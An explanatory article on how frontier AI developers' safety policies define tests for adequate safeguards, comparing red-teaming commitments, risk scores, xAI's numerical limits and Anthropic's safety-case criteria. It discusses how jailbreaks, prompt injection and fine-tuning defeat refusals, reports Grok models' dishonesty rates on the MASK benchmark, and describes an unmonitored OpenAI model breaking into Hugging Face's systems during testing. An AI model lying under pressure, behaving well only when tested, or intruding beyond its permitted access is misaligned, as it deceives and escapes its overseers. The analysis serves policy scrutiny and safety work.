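# How frontier AI developers have reworded the test for adequate safeguards

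## What an adequacy test is and which policies contain one

A frontier AI safety policy sets out how the developer of a highly capable AI model will assess and limit catastrophic risk from that model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind and xAI later issued similar policies. Developers adopt these policies voluntarily. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lawmakers have since built on them in California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

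The policies cover only very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems as examples. Lesser harms fall under other rules, such as Anthropic's Usage Policy.

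A developer has to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, and then whether the safeguards it has built are good enough. The adequacy test is the part of a policy used to make the second decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote theirs between 2023 and 2026.

### Thresholds and safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2024) set one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is similar: a model crosses it if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

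OpenAI also has a "Critical" threshold, for abilities that could open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and in 2025 it committed to halting further development until it had specified what safeguards would meet that standard. OpenAI had placed earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol at High, but in August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding and reported that, with the right tools, Astra could discover unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

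A developer can act before it has proof that a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

Deployment safeguards stop users from getting a deployed model's help in causing a catastrophe. They include refusals, monitoring, vetted access for trusted customers, and classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models that check users' messages and the main model's answers for dangerous content. An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company planned to layer these safeguards. Some classifiers would score each answer while the model was still producing it. Slower, more expensive ones would examine the text afterwards, and a response team would fix any weaknesses that were found.

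People usually get past such defences with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer built it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so finding one can undo a great deal of protection. Developers look for these weaknesses by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave.

Security safeguards protect a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from theft. A thief with the weights can run the model on other machines without the developer's classifiers and monitoring. Anthropic's 2024 plans included requiring several people to authorize any access to the weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Residual risk is the danger that remains after all these measures.

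### Why a threshold is not enough

The fact that a model has crossed a threshold does not show how good its safeguards are. A company could add refusals, a classifier and a bug bounty (a reward for anyone who reports a flaw), describe all of them truthfully, and still sell a product whose safeguards a patient amateur can break in an afternoon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that a system's potential for misuse in making biological weapons depends on its developers' choice of safeguards and on their methods of testing them.

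The two questions also require different experiments. Under version 2.0, Anthropic measured capability by testing models without safety mechanisms, since training a model to be harmless can hide what it can do. Testers have to attack the system with every defence switched on to judge the safeguards.

The earliest policies did not separate the two as clearly. OpenAI (2023), in its trial framework, scored each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and ran the same evaluations before and after adding its mitigations. The score after mitigation determined what the company could do with the model. Anthropic at first used the term "AI Safety Level" for both models and the safeguards around them, then narrowed it to the safeguards in 2024. Since then, it has been easier to ask what makes safeguards adequate under either company's policy.

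### The five parts of an adequacy test

An adequacy test has five parts, and a developer can change any of them without touching the rest.

- The object of the test, meaning the thing the developer examines. It may be one safeguard, the whole product as the public meets it, or the company's risk across many models. In version 2.0 Anthropic set separate criteria for deployment and for security, and wanted both to hold even where a partner company ran the model.
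- The required result. This might be a number of successful attacks, a score, a level of risk or the strength of an argument.
- The evidence that counts. Red-teaming, audits and expert opinion are common kinds. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the company also drew on its experience with earlier models to argue that hidden misalignment in the current ones was unlikely.
- The decision-maker. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, have had the final word since at least 2024. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.
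- The consequence of failure. The developer may have to stop training, hold back a release, add protections or merely explain itself. In the announcement of its 2025 framework, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company gave its advisory group a range of responses, from approving a release to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections.

Who must approve a decision can depend on the argument for it. Under Anthropic's current policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve a Risk Report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk". This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger, given the risks that other developers' models unavoidably pose. Outside reviewers, where the policy calls for them, publish comments but have no veto.

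An invented case shows how one part of an adequacy test can determine whether a model is released. Suppose a company called Norland has a model that could help a chemistry student make a nerve agent. Norland promises that before release, twenty outside chemists will each spend fifty hours trying to get a workable production method out of the model with its safeguards in place. If any of them succeeds, Norland will not release the model. The head of safety certifies the outcome. On the last afternoon, one chemist succeeds, so Norland cancels the release.

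In a second version of the policy, the chemists, the hours, the official and the penalty for failure stay the same, and only the required result changes. Norland will release the model if the head of safety concludes, after the same exercise, that ordinary users are unlikely to obtain a workable method. This time the head of safety can reason that the one success took an expert nearly fifty hours, and that monitoring would have caught a real attacker well before that. Norland then releases the model without breaking its commitment.

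The revised promise is looser in this case, but not in every case. If all twenty chemists had failed but the head of safety knew of a jailbreak from another source, the original wording would have allowed the release, while the revised wording could have stopped it. A fixed result binds the company to the outcome of one exercise, even if that exercise missed something. Using judgment lets the company consider more evidence, but makes it much harder for an outsider to show that the company got the answer wrong.

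### The versions and their dates

The table gives the form of each test in a phrase. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI exclude any revisions made after September 2025.

| Date | Policy | Form of the adequacy test |
|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Stated result from expert red-teaming |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI beta | Ceiling on the risk score after mitigation |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Levels of safeguard matched to levels of capability |
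| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Documented case against listed criteria |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Safety case reviewed by an internal body |
| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | As in 2.0 |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI version 2 | Judgment that risk is sufficiently minimized |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | As in 2.0, with a narrower security standard |
| August 2025 | xAI | Ceiling on rates measured in benchmark tests |
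| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Safety case reviewed by an internal body |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Finding in the company's own Risk Report |
| April 2, 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | As in 3.0 |
| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | As in 3.0, with a larger role for the Trust |
| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | As in 3.0 |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | As in 3.0, with new rules on who sees the full report |

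Anthropic changed the form of its test twice, in October 2024 and in February 2026. Its smaller revisions mostly adjusted thresholds, but a few changed the test itself. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that the ASL-3 security safeguards had to stop. Anthropic requires these safeguards for models that could help with such weapons. Version 3.2 changed the evidence available for the test by letting the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before.

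Version 3.4 is still the latest on the policy page that Anthropic (2026) updated on December 2. OpenAI announced on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would "evolve" its framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. No finished replacement seems to have appeared by early December, so the April 2025 text remains in place.

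### Wording and practice

A policy's wording sets the minimum to which outsiders can hold a developer. Weaker wording does not by itself show weaker practice, because a developer can do more than it has promised or fall short of a strict promise. Outsiders need other evidence to learn what the developer actually does.

Anthropic's recent conduct illustrates the gap between what a company's policy commits it to and what the company does. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic declined to commit itself to its own industry-wide recommendations regardless of what competitors do. It committed to delaying development only in certain competitive situations and said it might pause in others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company halted the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures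 could keep up. A reader could not have predicted this from those clauses alone. Anthropic had also set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It calls such goals public targets, not hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this one on October 6, almost three months early.

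Strict wording can also cause problems. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed a year under version 1.0 and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one field the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy specified. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, though it was assessing itself. In response to these problems, it changed the policy, extending the interval to six months and dropping the fixed margin.

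OpenAI's safety practice lapsed and then tightened under its framework of April 2025, without a change to the framework's adequacy test. In 2026 one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Afterwards OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also made monitoring compulsory for its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. This monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity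 it monitors.

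## Tests that require a stated result

A developer meets a required-result test only if it carries out an exercise and observes a stated outcome. When Anthropic announced version 1.0 of its policy in September 2023, it promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model that showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse under attack by world-class red-teamers, and contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". A company that had promised only to perform red-teaming could find and document a serious flaw, then release the model without breaking its promise.

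Three months later OpenAI set a different requirement, a ceiling on a model's risk score. In 2025 xAI, the maker of Grok, set numerical limits on how often its models could answer dangerous questions or lie.

### Experts who try and fail

Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own. Anthropic set conditions for training such a model, mostly about security, and separate conditions for using it. The conditions for use applied to the company's own staff as well as to customers.

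Anthropic's main condition for use was that world-class experts, working with prompt engineers (people skilled at phrasing requests to a model), attack the deployment thoroughly and "fail to elicit" information that significantly enables catastrophic misuse. They had to cover at least cybersecurity and the most extreme chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with the system's harmlessness training and misuse detection in place. Anthropic expected at least many dozens of hours of work per topic, and it wanted specialists in the particular threat, not students or people with a general background in the field. It also suggested a controlled experiment to compare how far people about as skilled as real attackers got with the model and how far a similar group got without it.

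The hours and the expertise matter because weak testers make this kind of test easy to pass. A single expert who gets past the safeguards shows that they can fail, but a pass shows only that these experts did not get past them in the time they had.

The test also applied to every form of access that Anthropic deployed. A company may offer the same model on a chat website, through a programming interface and through a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the model further on their own data. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's refusals, so safeguards that work on the website may fail in the fine-tuning service. Anthropic required that red-teamers using each of these routes find "no practically important catastrophic misuse". It admitted that this might be difficult or impossible if it released the weights or offered fine-tuning without moderation. In practice, the condition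 nearly ruled out publishing the weights of any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic's obligations continued after a model had passed. If the company learned of a new jailbreak or detection failure that enabled catastrophic harm, it would fix the problem promptly, for example within half the time in which the catastrophe could realistically occur. If a terrorist group would need six months to turn the model's instructions into a weapon, Anthropic would have three months. If a hacker could use the model's help to bring down a power grid within two days, the deadline would be one day. This adjusts the deadline to the threat, but someone has to estimate how long an attack would take, and a patch does not remove instructions that an attacker has already copied.

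The other items on the list were measures that Anthropic had to have in place, with no set result to achieve. It would run classifiers to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse and keep inputs and outputs available for at least 30 days. It would monitor internal use in the same way, and also watch for unexpected attempts by the AI to act in the outside world. It would share findings about vulnerabilities with other laboratories. In limited cases, it could give vetted users, such as cancer researchers, access to abilities that were too dangerous for general release. Anthropic needed both these measures and the red-teaming result, and neither could substitute for the other.

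Anthropic said it would delay deployment if it could not meet the conditions, and it committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to wait. It described its red-teaming and security commitments as "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two. It also refused to include other companies' language models in the background risk it compared its own models against, because doing so could start a race to the bottom. The "marginal risk" argument in its current policy depends on including them.

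### A second score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes the ability to acquire resources and survive without human help. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score with mitigations in place was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below.

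A model rated "medium" in the CBRN category still gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. A high-risk model gives that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, or enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI reasoned that better help for experts added limited risk, because they already had much of the expertise and had reputations to protect.

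OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests could therefore produce different results for the same model. With all its safeguards on, a model might give a professional virologist useful laboratory tips for growing a known pathogen. OpenAI could score it medium and release it. Anthropic would have to decide whether the tips significantly enabled a catastrophe. It could not dismiss the result just because an expert had been asking, since its testers were meant to be experts on these threats.

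OpenAI based the score mainly on evaluations of what it called the "worst known case". Before mitigation, its staff would test versions of the model that they had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. They would look for the worst case again after adding the mitigations. They would repeat the evaluations as often as needed to catch a meaningful change in ability, including whenever effective computing power more than doubled. OpenAI would also use outside red-teaming and reports of real misuse to set the score, and independent auditors would reproduce the results or review the methods.

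OpenAI illustrated this with a sample scorecard, using invented results and leaving most of the percentages as "X%". In one evaluation, biologists with doctorates try to write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent, some with only a search engine and some with GPT as well. If the second group does no better, that supports a score of low. In another, the model, helped by extra software, completes some freelance jobs before mitigation and none afterwards, which helps lower its autonomy score from medium to low.

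The limit on further development applied to even more dangerous models. If a model reached "critical" risk before mitigation, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to reduce the risk to "high" before continuing development, except for work that improved safety. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not start critical-risk tasks without explicit instructions. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that mitigations should not count at this level, because a model that can persuade almost anyone of anything, or break out of the company's systems, is already dangerous during training. He still thought the framework had exceeded expectations.

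In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman praised the general approach of making deployment and development depend on test results "in a prespecified way". He later retracted most of his praise for OpenAI's version because he thought the thresholds were too high. Committing to thresholds in advance does not prevent a developer from setting them too high.

### Where the tests already needed judgment

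Anthropic's test was less exact than "fail to elicit" suggests. In the invented Norland case, a single success by any of the twenty chemists stopped the release. Under version 1.0, what the experts extracted counted against the model only if it reached a certain level of "sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail, and frequency." If one chemist in twenty had obtained a workable method once, Anthropic could have argued that this was not frequent enough. If a tester had obtained nine correct steps out of ten, it could have argued that the answer was not accurate enough.

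Anthropic also described the pass mark in several ways. The experts had to find nothing that "significantly" enabled catastrophic misuse, while the rule on other forms of access referred to misuse of practical importance. In the same document, Anthropic also promised not to deploy until thorough red-teaming "finds no risk of catastrophe", and its announcement referred to any "meaningful" risk. These wordings give the same result in extreme cases, such as a model that explains how to make a nerve agent on request, but a model that gave a skilled attacker modest help could pass under the first and fail under the third.

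Other details were provisional. Anthropic wrote "we will refine this methodology", so the many dozens of hours were an expectation rather than a minimum. Anthropic did not define "thoroughly". The halfway deadline for patches was only an example, although a summary table in the policy referred to "maximum jailbreak response times".

OpenAI's levels also depended on adjectives. The phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" appears in the definitions of medium, high and critical CBRN risk, and much of the difference between them is who receives the help. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and gave no formula for turning evaluation results into a level. It also noted that restricting a model to trusted parties might lower the score. Rerunning the evaluations on a mitigated model would not show how carefully OpenAI had chosen those parties, so someone would have had to judge that separately.

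Mowshowitz worried about how OpenAI would lower a model's risk score. On a scale where medium is 2 and high is 3, he could accept a product that was robustly at 2.0. But a company could also aim for 2.9, or adjust its mitigations against its own evaluations until the model technically passed. In the sample scorecard, mitigations reduced the model's ability to persuade people about politics. He pointed out that if they did so by making the model refuse political requests, it could still be dangerously persuasive about everything else.

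In the ASL-3 deployment measures, Anthropic named no one to decide that the experts had failed. The experts would report what they found, and Anthropic would decide whether the findings amounted to a pass. The Responsible Scaling Officer had to report quarterly to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust on any deficiencies in carrying out the policy. The company would publish evaluation results after deployment "where possible".

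OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised and its leadership decided, as they do now. Leadership could also act without the group, and the board could reverse leadership's decisions. In OpenAI's example of a model with high persuasion risk, an outside audit confirms the lower score before release, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". Mowshowitz wanted the technical team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto over risky releases. He compared OpenAI's arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but could not stop.

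Even with these gaps, the tests narrowed what a company could dispute. If a red-teamer had extracted instructions for a weapon, the company could still have argued about whether the instructions were good enough to matter, but other specialists could have read the transcript and judged that.

Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of its policy in October 2024, before it had held any model to ASL-3, so it never had to apply that version's test with a finished product waiting for release. OpenAI dropped its post-mitigation scores in April 2025, when it moved to the separate reports on capabilities and safeguards that *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes.

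### xAI's numerical limits

A numerical threshold seems to avoid arguments about words such as "significantly". In February, xAI (2025) published a draft with a table of benchmarks and thresholds to be filled in later. For the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work, the entry was "X%", with 15 percent as an example. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, and the best language models had reached 35.4 percent.

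The finished policy, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), came out that August with two different limits. xAI called them its "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment:

- The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal benchmark of biology and chemistry questions. xAI developed the benchmark with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization.
- The model had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure.

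For biological and chemical weapons, xAI listed the steps its models should not substantially help with. These steps included planning an attack, getting around controls on supplies, producing dangerous pathogens and altering traits such as how easily a disease spreads. AI-powered filters would scan conversations for these topics and return a short refusal.

MASK asks a model about the same fact in two settings, one neutral and one that puts the model under pressure. In one example of the pressured setting, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure, the answer counts as a lie.

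xAI used four other benchmarks to measure dangerous knowledge and skills in biology, chemistry and hacking, including the virology test from the draft. None of them had a pass mark in the August policy. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training and instructing its models to refuse criminal requests, because outside assessments had found them less capable than a human professional. It planned to add more thresholds later.

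On their own, the two limits form a required-result test, but a closing passage on deployment decisions leaves xAI some room to release a model that has failed it. xAI wrote there that for some releases the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". It gave the reasonable example of a model with dangerous hacking skills, which might do more good than harm in the hands of trusted defenders, but it did not confine the passage to that example.

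### Low rates and high risk

A developer can meet a limit of 1 in 20 and still have a dangerous product. If each rewording of a forbidden question has an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50 percent at 14 attempts and reaches 90 percent at 45. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that refuses one version of a question may well refuse others. But the same average could come from a model that always answers 1 question in 20, and those might include the one an attacker needs.

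Universal jailbreaks make the average even less informative. In a test with 1,000 restricted questions, 20 for each of 50 jailbreaks, one jailbreak might always work while the other 49 never do. The answer rate would be 2 percent, well below xAI's limit, yet anyone who learned the working jailbreak could get an answer to every question. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, makes this objection. It also notes that xAI had not specified whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, and argues that xAI should red-team its safeguards and prepare to respond quickly to new attacks, which a fixed set of questions cannot replace.

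xAI was already selling Grok 4, and the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) named the model's expert-level biology as the area of highest concern. According to AI Lab Watch, Grok 4 still gave detailed procedures for making the nerve agent sarin when asked directly, about a week after xAI announced its safeguards. It stopped doing so soon afterwards.

Whether a system passes can depend on whether the test uses plain questions or attacks. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the input filter missed 3 percent of plain requests for restricted biology. It missed 20 percent when the requests included a prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system disregard its instructions. For chemistry, the figures were 0 and 12 percent. An outsider could not tell from these figures whether Grok 4.1 had met the limit, because the model might still refuse requests that the filter missed, and xAI did not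 identify the test set as the one named in its policy. xAI also disclosed in the card that, for the general refusal results in earlier model cards, it had mistakenly tested only the English prompts from a set that covered six languages.

A fixed rate can also be too strict. It gives every question the same weight, so a system could fail for giving a few answers that are in standard textbooks.

AI Lab Watch argued that the MASK benchmark mostly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which is a poor guide to whether it is secretly pursuing its own goals. A model with such goals might also notice the test and behave well. The limit of 1 in 2 is less demanding than it sounds, because evasions and refusals do not count as lies. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied in 63 percent of cases and gave honest answers in only 14 percent.

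### What happened to the limits

Still, a published number makes a breach easy to see. In late August 2025, about a week after adopting its policy, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. AI Lab Watch reported that the model's dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the result did not raise serious concerns because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and few people would use it as a general assistant. That may have been true, but the policy's limit made no exception for coding models, and xAI did not directly acknowledge exceeding it.

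Later models had lower rates, partly because xAI changed the test. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) used a modified version of MASK, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) regraded the benchmark so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying.

| Model | Date | MASK dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Original |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Original |
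| Grok 4.1, answering directly | November 2025 | 46% | Original |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning first | November 2025 | 49% | Original |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% | Modified |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% | Regraded |

The regrading is defensible, because a model that invents a mammoth while playing a zoo's marketing assistant is not obviously deceiving anyone. But the regrading also means that the last figure in the table does not measure the same thing as the first, so a limit of 1 in 2 would mean something different on each version.

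Grok 4.20 also came in a multi-agent version, for which xAI gave no MASK result because the test interfered with the agents' instructions. For restricted biology and chemistry, xAI wrote that its filter refused "almost all" direct requests, but gave no rate. Both limits were still in force, as xAI had kept them when it revised the policy in December and renamed it the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025).

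The next revision, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on June 30 and no longer sets numerical limits in its sections on weapons, loss of control or the acceptance of risk. xAI will now release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", with a margin of safety. Those sections still refer to thresholds and risk tiers, but the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

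In August, xAI reported that Grok 4.6 was below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry, but it did not say what the thresholds were. The framework's first draft had suggested a threshold of 15 percent on a virology test. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on that test with its safeguards off, although the draft may have meant a score with safeguards on. With safeguards on, the model refused every dangerous biology and chemistry request in two of xAI's internal test sets, so on those requests it would easily have met the old limit of 1 in 20.

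## Tests that require a convincing case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes it as "an assessable argument" showing how the developer has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. The writer starts with a main claim, for example that members of the public cannot get usable instructions for a nerve agent from a chatbot. The writer then divides it into smaller claims, perhaps that classifiers stop most such requests and that staff will notice the rest in time, and gives evidence for each. A reader can then check each step for weaknesses. Operators of nuclear plants and other hazardous sites have long written safety cases for their regulators, but AI developers have mostly written them for their own executives.

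Anthropic moved to this kind of test in October 2024, when it replaced the deployment rules of version 1.0 with a new ASL-3 Deployment Standard. In the changelog of version 2.0, Anthropic called the requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" and said that safety case methods had inspired its new way of judging safeguards. It wanted to be free to change the safeguards as it learned more about the risks. It first applied the standard to a model in May 2025 and kept it until February 2026.

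### The seven criteria

Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to evaluate whether its safeguards made it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". It could conclude that they did only if it satisfied seven criteria:

- Threat modeling: make "a compelling case" that it had mapped the threats and the routes by which someone could catastrophically misuse the system.
- Defense in depth: build a series of layers, each designed to catch attempts that got past the one before.
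- Red-teaming: run tests that demonstrate that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently.
- Rapid remediation: show that it would find and fix jailbreaks and other compromises in time.
- Monitoring: specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and review it regularly.
- Trusted users: set rules for giving selected users a version with fewer safeguards, and demonstrate that other controls make up the difference.
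- Third-party environments: document how models running on a partner company's systems would meet the other criteria.

The deployment rules in version 1.0 listed the subjects Anthropic's experts had to cover and did not require threat modeling. The new criterion was stricter in one way, because the company could no longer pass by testing only a few obvious routes. But it also removed the fixed minimum. Version 1.0 had required red-teaming on cybersecurity for any ASL-3 model. In version 2.0, only the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons called for ASL-3 deployment safeguards, and Anthropic put cyberattacks on a list of abilities that needed more investigation. A model with strong hacking abilities but little knowledge of these weapons would not automatically have had to meet the standard.

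For defense in depth, Anthropic gave the example of a high overall recall rate (the share of harmful requests that its refusal methods catch), but it set no figure. Three layers that each catch 90 percent of harmful requests would together let through only 1 in 1,000 if they failed independently. But a disguise that gets past one classifier can also get past the next, and if all three layers miss the same requests, 1 in 10 gets through. The number of layers is therefore weak evidence of how much they catch together, and a developer has to test them in combination.

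The requirement for rapid remediation became stricter. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to fix a flaw only after learning of it. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to show that it would identify and fix any compromise quickly enough to keep the overall system from "meaningfully increasing" an attacker's ability to cause catastrophic harm. If a jailbreak gave a terrorist the recipe for a weapon that took six months to build, a patch one week later would easily have met version 1.0's deadline of three months, half the build time. Anthropic would struggle to meet version 2.0's criterion, because the terrorist would already have the recipe. It might still argue that its staff would have alerted the police, a response it listed as an example.

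The monitoring criterion was also new. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to watch for misuse, but not to specify beforehand what data would indicate a safe system. The new criterion required it to do so, and Anthropic suggested drawing on responses to its jailbreak bounties and on analysis of past use. This is the closest the standard comes to a pass mark set in advance, although Anthropic chose both the evidence and the acceptable range.

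In version 1.0, Anthropic would give access to dangerous capabilities only to a select group of trusted users whose legitimate work depended on them. Version 2.0 dropped that restriction but required Anthropic to demonstrate that vetting, access controls, logging and similar measures gave "equivalent levels of assurance". The criterion on third-party environments mostly clarified an existing duty, since Anthropic already had to require its distribution partners, by contract, to follow the same or similar safety measures.

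Anthropic's deployment rules no longer required it to keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, only to arrange "any necessary retention of logs". Anthropic also removed the commitment to share red-teaming results and information about vulnerabilities with other laboratories.

### The red-teaming wording, phrase by phrase

The new red-teaming criterion replaced the main condition of version 1.0, which was that world-class experts try to extract dangerous help and fail. The table compares the two wordings.

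| Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "World-class experts" with prompt engineers | Testers not specified | Loosens |
| Testers work "under realistic circumstances" | Attackers have "realistic access levels and resources" | Clarifies whom the safeguards must stop |
| "fail to elicit" | "highly unlikely to be able to" elicit | Loosens |
| "frequency" is one of five qualities to weigh | "consistently" | Loosens |
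| "significantly enables" misuse | "greatly increases" the ability to cause harm | Loosens |
| No baseline in the red-teaming rule | "relative to other available tools" | Clarifies, and may loosen |
| All forms of access that Anthropic deploys | "any generally accessible systems" | Loosens for restricted access |
| The experts' failure is the result | The tests must demonstrate a claim about attackers | Tightens |
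| Many dozens of hours expected per topic | No hours given | Loosens |

Under the "fail to elicit" wording, people present at the tests could see the outcome that mattered. Nobody can directly observe whether a future attacker is "highly unlikely" to succeed, so Anthropic had to infer it from the tests. Anthropic could therefore discount a single success in those tests, much as the head of safety did in the second version of the Norland case.

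The same inference could count against the company. Suppose every expert failed, but each used only one account, which the system kept suspending. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could have treated this as a pass. Under version 2.0, it would have had to consider that a determined attacker can open hundreds of accounts, so the experts' failure would not have been enough if the test did not resemble a real attack.

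The word "consistently" makes sense when the attacker is a novice, because a model that gives one correct procedure and nine wrong ones is of limited use to someone who cannot tell them apart. Anthropic set its weapons threshold at help for people with basic technical backgrounds, so the word suits the main threat it had in mind. It suits attackers with some training, such as a chemist, much less well, because they might be able to pick out the correct procedure and would then need the model to succeed only once.

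The phrase "relative to other available tools" could matter most as other companies' models improve. In version 1.0, Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models in the background risk. In version 2.0, it kept a fixed baseline for the weapons threshold, comparing what attackers could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. But it gave no date for the "tools" in the red-teaming criterion and did not exclude rival chatbots.

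A model could therefore cross the threshold and then pass the red-teaming test for reasons that had nothing to do with its safeguards. For example, a competitor might release a free model in 2025 that explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen. If Anthropic's own model, with its safeguards on, leaked about the same amount of help, the leak would be serious compared with what was available in 2023 but would add almost nothing to what the competitor's model already provided. The criterion's wording allows either comparison, but a note elsewhere in the policy supports the stricter one, because Anthropic wrote that it aimed "to measure risk relative to the world in 2023".

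Together, the changes made the red-teaming test easier to pass. Anthropic gained room to explain away a success by its testers, and the threshold for what counted as dangerous help rose. In return, Anthropic had to connect its tests to real attackers.

### The missing pass mark

In a footnote to the red-teaming criterion, Anthropic declined to set a protocol (for example, "number of hours, level of access, or pass-fail criteria"). It reasoned that a principled pass mark depends on the company's other safeguards, including how good its monitoring is and how quickly it can respond to jailbreaks.

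The reasoning is sound but limited. In a hypothetical case, red-teamers at two companies each need thirty hours to find a universal jailbreak. One company detects heavy probing within an hour, suspends the account and retrains its classifiers overnight. The other reads its logs once a month. An attacker would get much more out of the second company's model, even though the red-team results are identical. A rule setting how long testers must fail would treat both products the same, rejecting them at fifty hours and accepting them at twenty.

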